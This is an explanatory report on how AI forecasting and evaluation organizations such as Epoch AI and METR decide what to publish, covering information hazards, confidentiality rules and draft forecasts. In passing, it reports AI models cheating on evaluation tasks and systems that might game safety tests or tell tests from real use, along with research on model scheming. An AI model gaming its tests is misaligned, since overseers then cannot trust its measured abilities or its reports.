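# How AI forecasting and trend-research organizations decide what to publish

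## Who publishes AI forecasts and trend data, and why might they hold something back?

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach particular abilities and what will follow. Trend research measures how AI's abilities and inputs, such as computing power, change over time, and projects those trends forward. The companies that build AI hold the best data, and outsiders usually see only part of it, and late. A few small organizations try to fill the gap with work they publish. What policymakers, investors and journalists know about the speed of AI progress therefore depends a good deal on what a small number of people choose to release, to whom, when and in how much detail. A disclosure practice is any regular way of making that choice.

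### The five organizations

Epoch AI is the closest thing the field has to a statistics office. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers compiling data on machine learning models, according to its *Making sense of AI*, and it now runs public databases of models, chips and data centers, tests new models and writes forecasts. Epoch AI (2026) reported that in 2025 it had 21 full-time staff, spent $5 million and counted 987,000 active users of its website. Publications of the US Federal Reserve and the International Energy Agency cite its work. Its largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, which gave $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Epoch AI also does paid work for some of the companies whose progress it measures, and its *Funders* page lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as clients, along with the EU AI Office, the British government and the investment firm Bridgewater.

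METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests the most advanced AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to judge whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It lists 27 technical staff. Most of its money comes from donations, including a large grant through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and a little comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free model access that the companies provide. In the first half of 2026, its staff examined the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Governments and AI companies use its results. Many developers have also adopted safety policies based on an idea METR prototyped, that safeguards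 should tighten as a model's measured abilities grow.

AI Impacts is much smaller. It maintains an online library of best-guess answers to questions about the future of AI, and it breaks large questions, such as how likely a sudden jump is, into smaller ones that someone can research. Katja Grace, who works there, wrote in a personal blog post that it had two full-time people, though it had once reached seven for a summer (Grace, 2022). She named no funders. The readers she had in mind were people with influential choices to make who were asking for help in understanding the situation, such as Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy.

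The AI Futures Project, a team of seven led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, writes scenarios. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might outgrow human control within a few years. Its money comes mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, and one large individual donor. On its fundraising page, the group reported raising $1.44 million from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors in 2025. It also reported about a million visitors to *AI 2027* and some 35 role-playing exercises in which players act as presidents and chief executives. These exercises present the forecasts to officials and company staff in private.

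Unlike the other organizations in this section, Open Philanthropy is a funder. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025, and Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped its founding donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, give away more than $4 billion. Its staff also wrote several of the most influential forecasts in the field. Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 when developers could afford the computing power to train a model able to do the hardest human work. Tom Davidson asked in 2023 how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. Joe Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would match a human brain. In a 2024 collection of these writings, Open Philanthropy staff stressed that the work represents no "institutional view", because none exists. The funder's Worldview Investigations team, which worked on such questions, has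 since closed, according to Forethought, a research group with similar aims. Forecasts still inform the funder's grantmaking. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance, says its strategy depends heavily on the expected timing of advanced AI, and that Epoch AI's reports often supply the numbers for Coefficient Giving's own analysis.

These five groups have ties to one another. Cotra now works at METR, and in January 2026 she sat on Epoch AI's board alongside Davidson. Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* lists Kokotajlo as a research advisor. METR paid Epoch AI to help build a software benchmark, and the AI Futures Project used Epoch AI's index of model abilities to set a parameter in its forecasting model. Agreement between two of these groups is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and if Epoch AI delays or rounds a number,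 that can affect another group's forecast.

### What they measure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed scoring method, so that anyone can compare models. A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model before its developer releases it. It requires the developer's cooperation and usually some agreement about confidentiality.

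METR's time horizon needs more explanation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as a way to express AI ability in human terms. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve giving the model's chance of success as a function of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through one half. In simplified form the curve is

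p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented model with h = 2 hours and b = 1. Its predicted success rate is 80% on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. The same model has a 50% time horizon of two hours and an 80% time horizon of thirty minutes, so a headline that drops the percentage has dropped something important.

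The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them. The AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. Its success rate also varies from task to task, so a 50% time horizon doesn't mean it has an even chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

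Equal steps on the time-horizon scale may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the figures for 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also mention that measurement is getting harder in the full title of METR's November update, shortened here to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

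### How a trend line could be dangerous

The usual term, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. Bostrom deliberately left aside the harms of falsehood and declined to weigh the harms he catalogued against the benefits of knowledge. Calling a chart an information hazard therefore means that publishing it carries a risk, but publishing it may still be the right decision.

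A standard example of information that is dangerous to publish is the genome of a lethal virus. If one believes that faster AI development is dangerous, a graph of computing power could also do damage in at least three ways, though it seems tame by comparison.

A published trend showing that more computing power has reliably produced more capable AI is close to a sales pitch. It may attract investment, which pays for the next system on the trend line. Bostrom calls this general pattern a development hazard, in which progress in a field of knowledge gives people new capabilities that have bad consequences even if nobody meant harm.

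Publishing trend data may also intensify an AI race. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Readers in Washington and Beijing could both conclude from this that they should hurry, whether to protect a lead or to close a gap.

Finally, a trend can point to a promising method. If a forecaster shows that most of last year's improvement came from one training technique, a developer that had ignored the technique learns that it is worth trying. Bostrom called this an idea hazard, where the general idea is enough for a competent team to fill in the details. He also described the attention hazard, where drawing attention to ideas or data that are already public can cause harm. This applies directly to trend research, much of which gathers scattered public facts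 and makes them easy to see.

All this probably matters less for the leading AI companies than for anyone else, since they know their own training compute and have little to learn from an outsider's estimate of it. A chart might influence investors, governments and developers further back, but they are also the people who most need good information. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, argues for openness in *What is Epoch?* (2025), saying that by default a few insiders hold most of the knowledge about AI and everyone else makes decisions with a limited and delayed view. He describes the organization as neutral on whether AI progress is good, and willing to do work that speeds it up so long as the main purpose is public understanding. That will not reassure someone who thinks a faster race could be catastrophic. But secrecy also has risks, and Bostrom observed that clumsy attempts at suppression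 often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable.

### Four reasons for holding work back

An organization might withhold a finding because publishing it would be dangerous, but people often assume this when the reason is more ordinary. It helps to distinguish four reasons for withholding a finding.

An organization may withhold a finding because publishing it could cause harm. Suppose a researcher studying the sources of AI progress discovers that a cheap, neglected training trick explains most of a rival company's gains. The result is correct and she has the right to publish it, but she withholds it because she does not want every developer to copy the trick.

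An organization may withhold information because it belongs to someone else. For example, an evaluator might test an unreleased model under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids one party to reveal what the other has shared, and learn the planned launch date. Publishing the date would endanger nobody, but the evaluator withholds it because he promised to.

An organization may hold back a forecast because the work is unfinished. Suppose a forecaster's spreadsheet gives 2034 as the most likely year for some milestone, and the day before release a colleague finds a formula error that could move the answer by five years. Delaying the release protects readers from a mistake. Keeping drafts private can also improve the work. Bostrom cites a study of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which found evidence that publishing detailed transcripts had stifled dissent and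 seemed to lower the quality of debate.

An organization may also hold back a finished, harmless result because readers are likely to misread it. For example, a team might find that a model has a 50% time horizon of eight hours, expect the headline "AI can now do a full day's work," and hold the number for a week while it writes an explanation. This worry is realistic. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported MIT Technology Review's judgment that readers had often misinterpreted METR's original chart. Strictly speaking, this falls outside Bostrom's concept, because the damage comes from a reader's false belief rather than from the true statement that was published.

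Reasons for withholding work differ in what would have to change before publication. Unfinished work has to be completed. Confidential information requires its owner's consent or the expiry of the confidentiality agreement. A result that people will misread needs clearer wording, so the risk of misreading seldom justifies withholding it permanently. Dangerous content may have to wait until others have found it independently, which may never happen.

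In practice, the reasons for withholding information overlap. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company had the right to redact non-public information before release. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This description fits both a trade secret and an information hazard, because helping a competitor catch up would cost Anthropic money and might also intensify a dangerous race. An outsider cannot tell which concern drove the decision, and a company has an obvious interest in citing safety.

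Sometimes an organization hasn't published a figure because it doesn't have one. METR's page of time horizons at one point listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without an estimate. METR attributes this to limited capacity. One evaluation involves about a thousand runs, manual checks for cheating by the model, and at least one to two weeks of calendar time.

### Policy, habit and single act

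Evidence about a disclosure practice comes in three grades, and they support different conclusions.

A written policy states in advance what the organization will do, precisely enough that an outsider could tell if the organization broke it. METR's policy on time horizons is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. Epoch AI has committed in writing to disclose any research sponsorship and any data access agreement with industry. Even these policies leave room for judgment, since METR, for example, alone decides which estimates it can stand behind.

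A stated habit is what an organization, or someone who works there, says it usually does. Epoch AI says it publishes all its research by default, but that this is not always possible, for instance when it advises governments on sensitive topics. Grace wrote that AI Impacts prioritizes publishing over private circulation among small networks. Such statements are informative about intentions, but they are very hard to test because any exception is compatible with "usually". Grace's is also one person's account from 2022, and she said it was not an official statement.

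OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and Epoch AI at first disclosed this only to contributors who asked, which Sevilla has called a mistake. This is solid evidence about one project, but it doesn't by itself show what Epoch AI does in general. Still, an act that contradicts a stated habit should lower one's confidence in that habit. Most of the public evidence about these five organizations consists of stated habits and single acts. Written policies are rarer and tend to cover narrow matters, such as when to post a score.

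## Who inside the organization decides whether a piece of work is released?

Epoch AI publicly described its procedure two days after it launched on June 27, 2022. *Announcing Epoch* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) introduced the organization on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with limited time and money. The post mentioned that The Economist had featured the organization's work on training compute. A reader pointed out that the magazine had run it under the title "The blessings of scale" and asked how Epoch AI chose what to analyze and how to present it, since getting more people excited about bigger models could do harm. Jaime Sevilla, the director, replied with what he called the current publication policy.

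### Epoch AI's objection rule

The policy had four parts:

1. Epoch AI's staff announce that they intend to publish a paper or blog post, and any member of staff can object.
2. If someone objects, the staff discuss it. If they conclude that the work would cause harm, and that the harm outweighs the benefits, they don't publish.
3. If they can't agree, they take the issue to some "trusted partners" and ask for advice.
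4. Epoch AI shares some of its unpublished work privately, case by case.

Any staff member can therefore force a discussion about whether to release a piece of work, but nobody can veto the release. The work is released unless someone objects and persuades colleagues that the harm would be larger than the benefit.

In his reply, Sevilla didn't name the trusted partners Epoch AI would ask. At the time, it worked closely with Open Philanthropy and with Rethink Priorities, a research group that was also its fiscal sponsor, but he didn't identify either as one of them. He also didn't explain who decides if the staff still disagree after hearing the outsiders' advice. This may hardly have mattered for a founding team of seven, who could usually talk until they settled something, but it would matter more in an organization of 21.

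As evidence, the rule falls between a written policy and a stated habit. Sevilla wrote it down precisely enough for an employee to tell if Epoch AI broke it, but an outsider couldn't tell because the announcements, objections and discussions are all private.

### Where the filtering happens

Another forum user, Zach Stein-Perlman, asked how often anyone had objected and with what result. On July 1, Sevilla recalled three in-depth conversations about particular pieces of work, none of which had led to a substantive change. He could also think of at least three cases in which Epoch AI had dropped a project or edited information out of an article, guided by thoughts such as "we may not want to call attention about this topic". This concern is close to Bostrom's attention hazard. Sevilla added that the team was generally good at noticing in advance when something might be controversial, or when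 it could present a point less conspicuously.

The formal procedure had led to no substantive changes, although people had removed something at least three times using informal judgment. Most of the filtering seems to have happened earlier than the rule would suggest, when people were choosing projects or revising drafts. Stein-Perlman replied that he had expected this but was surprised that the policy focused on stopping finished work. Sevilla agreed and said he expected most such discussions to end in edits.

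These figures are only one person's recollection, given four days after the launch, although the group had already worked together as volunteers. They also combine dropping a project, which might deprive the public of a whole study, with cutting a detail from an article. The rule may have had an effect even though three discussions changed nothing, because an author who knows that any colleague can object may take out an awkward paragraph before announcing anything.

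Early filtering is also much harder for an outsider to see. A project that nobody started leaves no evidence, whereas a blocked paper leaves a draft, someone who objected to it and perhaps a co-author who disagreed with the decision. The objection rule also gives staff no say over ideas they never heard about. The people who choose topics may therefore have more influence over what the public learns than those who approve the final text.

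AI Impacts also appears to rely on its choice of topics. Grace acknowledged in 2022 that some research may be better done privately, "but such research is not our project." She didn't explain what AI Impacts would do if a project that looked harmless at the start produced a dangerous finding. This could easily happen, since she said the organization concentrates on questions whose answers it doesn't know. It also had a list of about a hundred possible projects, so researchers could pass over a worrying topic without anyone noticing or formally deciding that it was hazardous.

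Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend), is a useful comparison because its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, also co-founded Epoch AI. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that every new project starts at the highest level of privacy, with the burden of proof on anyone who wants to lower it. Epoch AI's 2022 rule put the burden on anyone who wanted to withhold work. The difference matters most when everyone is busy or unsure, because the work is then released under Epoch AI's rule but stays private under Apollo Research's norms.

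Apollo Research also weighs benefits and risks before it runs an experiment, and goes ahead only if the benefits clearly outweigh the harms. The stricter default suits its subject, because a method for getting a model to behave deceptively is more obviously open to misuse than a table of training compute compiled from public sources. But Apollo Research doesn't identify who decides whether to lower a project's privacy level.

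### Does Epoch AI still use the rule?

There is no public sign that the 2022 rule still applies. Sevilla didn't mention it in his June 2025 account of how Epoch AI makes decisions. It also doesn't appear in the governance section of the 2025 impact report or in Epoch AI's *support us*, a page of funding disclosures and answers to common questions. The staff may have kept the rule as an internal custom, replaced it, or stopped using it as the organization grew.

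In the 2025 statement, Sevilla committed Epoch AI to always sharing what the data shows and not tailoring it to fit a narrative. Strictly speaking, this is compatible with the old rule, because an organization can report honestly on everything it publishes and still decline to publish on some topics. The commitment fits less well with his 2022 remark about less conspicuous framing, because an understated headline can be accurate and still leave readers thinking that less has happened than they would have thought after reading a more striking one.

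A bigger difficulty is that Epoch AI takes no position on whether AI progress is good. The rule asked staff to judge whether a publication would do harm, and the harm the forum reader had in mind was that excitement about scaling would bring powerful AI sooner. A neutral organization can't easily count that as a harm. Individual employees could, but Sevilla says the staff disagree about whether advancing AI will benefit society, so an objection on these grounds would probably end up with the trusted partners. Other kinds of objections would be easier to handle. For example, Epoch AI has analyzed AI models of biological sequences for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, and people who disagree about AI progress might still agree that some biological details should not be published.

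An objection rule also depends on having staff who are inclined to object. Hobbhahn left Epoch AI to start an AI safety organization. Tamay Besiroglu, another co-founder, left with three other employees to start Mechanize, a company that makes data for automating work. People with such different views would presumably have objected to different things, so each departure changes which work would draw objections under the same written rule.

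The volume of work has grown too. In 2025, Epoch AI published 38 short data analyses, 40 newsletter issues and 14 reports and papers, or nearly two pieces a week. At that rate, staff could still announce each piece and wait for objections, but they could rarely discuss one in depth. The newsletter also includes commentary by individual authors, some of it openly speculative.

Sevilla was already arguing for openness in 2022, so none of this is a reversal. In the same forum thread, he wrote that he wished more people in AI thought about how publications can do harm, but that the AI safety field had become too cautious. He doubted that talk of scaling would lead the major companies to invest much more, since their incentives were already huge. Before taking on a partner, Epoch AI now asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. This makes it harder for a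 client to decide what is published, but it doesn't establish who inside Epoch AI makes that decision.

### METR's six levels of confidentiality

Much of what METR's staff know belongs to AI companies that have given it access to unreleased models, so its written rules deal mostly with who may know something in the first place. METR has published a description of these rules, accurate as of February 17, 2026.

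Under the policy, every piece of information has one of six confidentiality levels. METR names only the two ends of the scale, public and internally siloed. The policy covers information about METR's funding, policy work, relationships with AI companies and access to models. Staff begin the names of documents and chat channels with the level, so that nobody has to remember it. They can't share a document outside METR without explicitly marking it for sharing.

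METR's tightest restrictions apply to unreleased models. Only the researchers directly involved in an evaluation may know which company made the model, what the model can do and when the evaluation will take place, and only they can see the text the model produces. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and to the company as the "playful-panda lab", even when both people in a conversation know the real names. For each evaluation, METR also makes a secret copy of its software that only those researchers can open. METR shares its own methods and tasks more widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of that work.

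METR trains new employees one to one and has them practice handling realistic awkward questions. It logs slips and near misses and reviews them afterwards. Some of the slips it warns about are mundane, such as a revealing meeting title on the screen outside a conference room.

METR staff must also base any comment about AI companies on public information alone. They may say that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or that METR found one company's model more capable than another's on general autonomy tasks. They should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no lab has anything close to being able to do a certain task. Listeners know that METR tests unreleased models, so they would reasonably take such a remark as information about those models, even if the speaker was only guessing from press reports.

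METR doesn't let individual researchers make sweeping claims about the state of the field, but it makes an exception for official communication. This exception is one of the few clues to who decides. METR doesn't say who approves an official statement, who assigns the six levels or who can lower one.

Public prediction markets, websites where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, raise the same problem. METR lists forecasting there on topics where staff may have inside knowledge as an easy way to slip up. Suppose a METR researcher who is testing an unreleased model bets heavily that its maker will release something by March. She hasn't told anyone anything, but her bet has moved the price, and people who recognize her account can guess why. METR describes this as a risk to watch for and has not published an outright ban, but it still constrains staff in a field where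 many people forecast in public for fun.

These rules protect other people's secrets, so they wouldn't by themselves stop METR from publishing a dangerous discovery that it fully owned. When METR was still called ARC Evals, it had a separate oversight committee for that problem. ARC Evals' *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* explains that the organization's experiments could cause harm without proper supervision, and that publishing its methods in full could make it easier to develop harmful capabilities. The committee was meant to help ARC Evals keep the risks it imposed small compared with those that AI developers impose, and to hold it accountable if it failed. METR's 2026 description of its confidentiality measures doesn't mention the committee.

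### Why a simple denial gives something away

Another slip on METR's list is confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, which can give away secrets in other cases. If METR's researchers answer a journalist's questions about rumored models with "no" whenever they have no access and "no comment" whenever they do, the journalist will soon work out that "no comment" means yes.

Even occasional denials leak information. Say the journalist starts with even odds that METR has access. If the researcher always declines to answer, the odds stay even. If she always declines when METR has access, but denies it half the time when METR doesn't, then a refusal raises the odds to two to one in favor of access. And if people know that METR is testing a model from one of four companies, honest denials about three of them identify the fourth. The only safe answer is one that staff give whether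 or not METR has access, and providing such an answer is presumably one purpose of the standard responses in METR's policy.

In 2022, Sevilla strongly downvoted Stein-Perlman's question about objections. When Stein-Perlman asked why, Sevilla said he wanted to discourage more conversation on the topic. He also thought it was bad policy to ask organizations whether they had secret projects, because those that did might have to lie. In the same comment, he concluded that he was overthinking the matter and said he had withdrawn his downvotes.

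He was probably right to withdraw them. An organization can keep a secret without lying if it routinely declines such questions. Stein-Perlman had also asked only how often staff objected and with what result, which was easier to answer than Sevilla feared. Sevilla gave rough counts without revealing the projects' topics. METR or Epoch AI could likewise report each year how many finished pieces they had held back as dangerous. Even a count might be revealing at a very small organization where everyone knows what each person works on, but the risk seems slight with a staff of twenty or more.

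Always declining to answer protects an organization that is withholding an embarrassing result as much as one that is withholding a dangerous finding. METR's approach makes good sense for questions about a particular company's model, but applying it to questions about METR's own decisions would leave the public with no way to judge them.

### Should METR publish time horizons at all?

The harms and benefits of publishing METR's time horizon are hard to weigh, because an AI system that could carry out long software tasks alone would have much of what it needs to speed up AI research. If companies started competing for the top of METR's chart, METR would be helping to bring about the capability it worries about most.

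In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR researcher David Rein told the podcaster Daniel Filan why METR measures this ability. He said METR's main concern is that AI systems will come to do most AI research, and that progress will then become extremely fast. One organization could gain a dangerous amount of power. The arguments that a system is safe could also fail, for example because the system understood its tests well enough to game them. METR wants to know how close such fast progress is, and whether it is possible at all, since a shortage of chips or data might hold it back however many AI systems were doing research.

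Rein said METR doesn't know at what time horizon a model would become dangerous. As a rough guide, he said METR would become a lot more concerned at 40 hours, a working week. He had been more confident in this kind of threshold before a METR trial found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20%. In May 2026, METR could measure time horizons reliably only up to 16 hours, so it could not have confirmed that a model had reached 40 hours.

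This explains why METR measures, but not why it publishes the results. The fullest argument for publishing, Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), predates the time-horizon metric. Christiano wrote it at the request of the ARC Evals team, which he had encouraged from the start. He spoke only for himself, and described the team as broadly sympathetic but wanting a wider discussion first. ARC Evals had just published an account of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without transcripts or details of the agents it had built. Christiano thought it should eventually share much more.

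Christiano's main claim is that people handle risk badly when they underestimate AI. A developer that thinks its model is weak will spend too little on security, or will wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments react largely to what AI can do, so they will react late if they don't know what it can do. Christiano thought that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the overall risk by tens of percent. In what he called a wild guess, he put the benefits of sharing at five to ten times the harm from acceleration.

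He thought that the costs were small partly because the people driving progress, who work with the models every day, learn the least from published results. He also argued that speeding up AI now uses up easy gains and so slows it down later, and that later time is more valuable, because researchers will then have more dangerous systems to study and governments will be paying attention. In simplified form, the net value of speeding up AI by one day now is

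V = rw − 1

where r is the fraction of that day that comes back later as slower progress, and w is how much more a later day is worth than a day now. For improvements to AI agents, Christiano guessed that r was about 0.5, and he put w at about 2 or more. With r = 0.5 and w = 2, V is zero and the speedup costs nothing on balance. But he was sympathetic to values of r anywhere from 0 to 0.9. At r = 0 the whole day is lost, and at 0.9 the speedup is a clear gain. The sign of the answer depends on a number that he could only guess.

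Later evidence has weakened one of Christiano's supporting arguments. He thought that agents built from language models were an unusually safe kind of AI, and that they might become as useful as humans before showing any serious tendency to exploit flaws in how people score them. METR now has to check its test runs by hand for cheating. His case for sharing information doesn't depend on this argument, though, because he meant the five-to-ten estimate to hold even without the special advantages of agents.

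By this argument, the time-horizon chart should change the public's views more than those of the leading AI companies. The companies openly aim to build AI that can do AI research, and they can run similar tests themselves, while most of the public doesn't know that such AI might be feasible soon. If the chart's main effect were to speed up AI development, one would also expect to see companies asking METR how to make their models better agents, business customers choosing between models by time horizon, and developers setting time-horizon targets in their product plans.

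The strongest reply concerns a different group, investors. It comes from the essay *measuring is not enough anymore*, whose author built one of the tasks in METR's suite and is now less proud of having done so. The author looked into who uses METR's chart and found a January 2026 post by two partners at Sequoia Capital, a leading venture capital firm. They called the performance of long-horizon agents the "one exponential curve to bet on" and cited METR's measurements as evidence. An article in The Atlantic used the chart to argue that AI is not a bubble. The author concluded that the chart is more useful to AI companies, their investors and their suppliers than to ordinary people, who can already see roughly what AI can do by using it.

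The author also discussed the common comparison between METR's time horizon and Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Gordon Moore, who ran a chip company, called his law "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy" in 2000, because every firm invested enough to keep pace with it for fear of falling behind. The time horizon could become self-fulfilling in the same way, even if no company trained its models on METR's tasks.

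A commenter on the essay objected that the trend reflects how ability grows with computing power and research, which makes it closer to a law of physics than to Moore's law. The chart also came out in March 2025, too late to have influenced the earlier models on it, but that doesn't rule out an effect on later models. The comparison with physics is weaker, and Rein's view counts against it. He told AXRP that he sees the trend as closer to an economic model than to an ordinary benchmark, because competing firms drive it by putting in more and more money and computing power. If so, anything that helps those firms raise money also helps keep the trend going, possibly including a chart of it.

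The essay shows that prominent investors cite METR's chart, but not that they invested because of it. They could also see the companies' products and rising sales. The author concedes that governments seem to learn from the chart and may use it in their citizens' interest. The commenter gave an example of its use in judging safety. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1, METR extrapolated the time horizon aggressively and concluded that, if trends held, another six months of development would pose little risk of the kinds it had considered. On this evidence, publishing still looks like the better choice, though less clearly than Christiano's five-to-ten estimate would suggest. METR could release its figures less often or with less publicity, but the companies would still have their own tests, so most of the loss would fall on everyone else.

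Christiano also thought that a small group shouldn't act alone against the consensus about a risk. He believed that most researchers who think about AI safety supported sharing this kind of information, and said he would become more skeptical of sharing it if a majority of some relevant community opposed it. That would give people outside METR some influence over what it releases, but he cited no survey and didn't say who would be responsible for noticing if opinion changed.

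## Why are some forecasts circulated as drafts before, or instead of, formal publication?

An organization can let people read a forecast as a draft without formally publishing it. The best-known case began on September 18, 2020, when Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy posted a link on LessWrong, a discussion site used by many AI safety researchers, to a Google Drive folder containing her draft report on when AI might transform the world economy. Anyone could open the folder, but six years later there is no sign of a final version.

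### A report in a shared folder

In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra asked for feedback and warned readers that the numbers were still changing. She had written most of the report before July and hadn't fully worked in the comments she had received since. She asked readers not to share it widely "in a low-bandwidth way", for example by posting its key graphics on Facebook or Twitter. She explained that the report might contain errors and that its conclusions didn't yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

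The subject was transformative AI, which Cotra defined as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster. Her stand-in for its arrival date was the first year t in which a developer could afford to train it. In simplified form, the condition is

C / A(t) ≤ S(t) × H(t)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations that training would take with the methods of 2020, A(t) is the factor by which better algorithms have since reduced that number, S(t) is what a developer would spend on one training run, and H(t) is the number of operations a dollar buys. Cotra estimated C from biological comparisons, such as the computing power of the human brain, so people usually call the report "Bio Anchors". Her estimates of C covered about 22 orders of magnitude, which makes the largest ten billion trillion times the smallest. The median date was 2053, and she rounded it to 2050.

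Cotra had good reason to worry about bare graphics, because a chart on Twitter would have shown one curve without the choices behind it. In an interview on the AXRP podcast in May 2021, Filan asked what would happen if algorithms stopped improving. Cotra changed the input on the spot, and the chance of transformative AI by 2036 fell from about 20% to 12%. Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, recalled setting each parameter in her spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030.

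Filan also asked Cotra when, if ever, she would finalize the report. Cotra wasn't sure. She was burned out on it and didn't think it was worth the further changes and consultations that Open Philanthropy's website would require. She also cited an information hazard, because people she respected worried that if the report looked too official, someone in the technology industry might tweet it and encourage more investment in AI capabilities. Cotra said she wasn't strongly convinced of this. Her 2020 announcement hadn't mentioned the worry, so readers who followed her request knew only some of the reasons for it.

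The two kinds of concern have opposite implications for finishing the report. More work would fix errors, but if the danger is that a polished report will attract investors, more work increases that danger, and it is safest to leave the report as a draft permanently. Draft status also kept almost nothing from a determined reader, since an AI company could download the whole model and change the inputs. At most, it might have deterred people who wouldn't bother to open a Google Drive folder.

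### How far the draft spread

Specialists found the report quickly. A forecasting newsletter linked to it within two weeks, and the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, made it the headline of its October 14 issue. In December, a reader cross-posted Ajeya Cotra's announcement to the Effective Altruism Forum with her permission. Kokotajlo called it the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines and said all discussion of the topic should begin there. By July 2026, about 190 posts and comments had linked to the announcement, counting cross-posts separately.

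Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and leader of Open Philanthropy, wrote one of those posts in August 2021, summarizing the method "in a nutshell" for a wider audience. Eleven months earlier, Cotra had asked readers not to pass on a simplified version of the report. Karnofsky may well have explained it carefully, but a reader could reasonably have concluded that the restriction no longer applied.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, criticized the method in December 2021, and Karnofsky replied the same month. Reviews by David Roodman and Jennifer Lin appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in September and November 2022, when the draft had already been in use for two years. Cotra had described Roodman as a colleague, so only Lin's review was strictly external.

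Cotra released her own revision on August 2, 2022, as a LessWrong post titled *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. The word "personal" served the same purpose as the 2020 disclaimer. Less than an hour later, according to the timestamps, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum reduced the update to two dates in its title, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*.

In early 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the report was the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s, but that its dates in the 2050s were no longer plausible. The show notes for the audio version, Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), still link to the Google Drive folder.

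The draft label clearly didn't limit the report's influence among people who think about AI forecasts. It's harder to judge whether the label kept the report away from investors. Investment in AI has grown enormously since 2020, but ChatGPT and its successors are enough to explain that, and nobody can know what effect a polished report on Open Philanthropy's website would have had. The titles of the 190 links suggest that most come from the kind of detailed discussion Cotra had invited. The lack of an official launch probably did more than the word "draft" to keep the report out of general view.

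### Open Philanthropy's retreat from full openness

Cotra's reluctance to prepare an official version fitted a change Open Philanthropy had made four years earlier. Until September 2016, it published a detailed account of most grants, according to its *Why we don't write in detail about every grant*. After that, it still wrote up some grants in detail, but no longer by default.

Karnofsky (2016) gave two reasons in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*. First, Open Philanthropy had moved into fields where it relied on long conversations with experts, and fully explaining its reasoning in public had come to take a great deal of time. He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about risks from advanced AI, with help from others, and the posts still gave only a broad outline. Second, the public offered few useful criticisms because it never saw the full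 case, and most of the helpful ones came from people who already knew the field.

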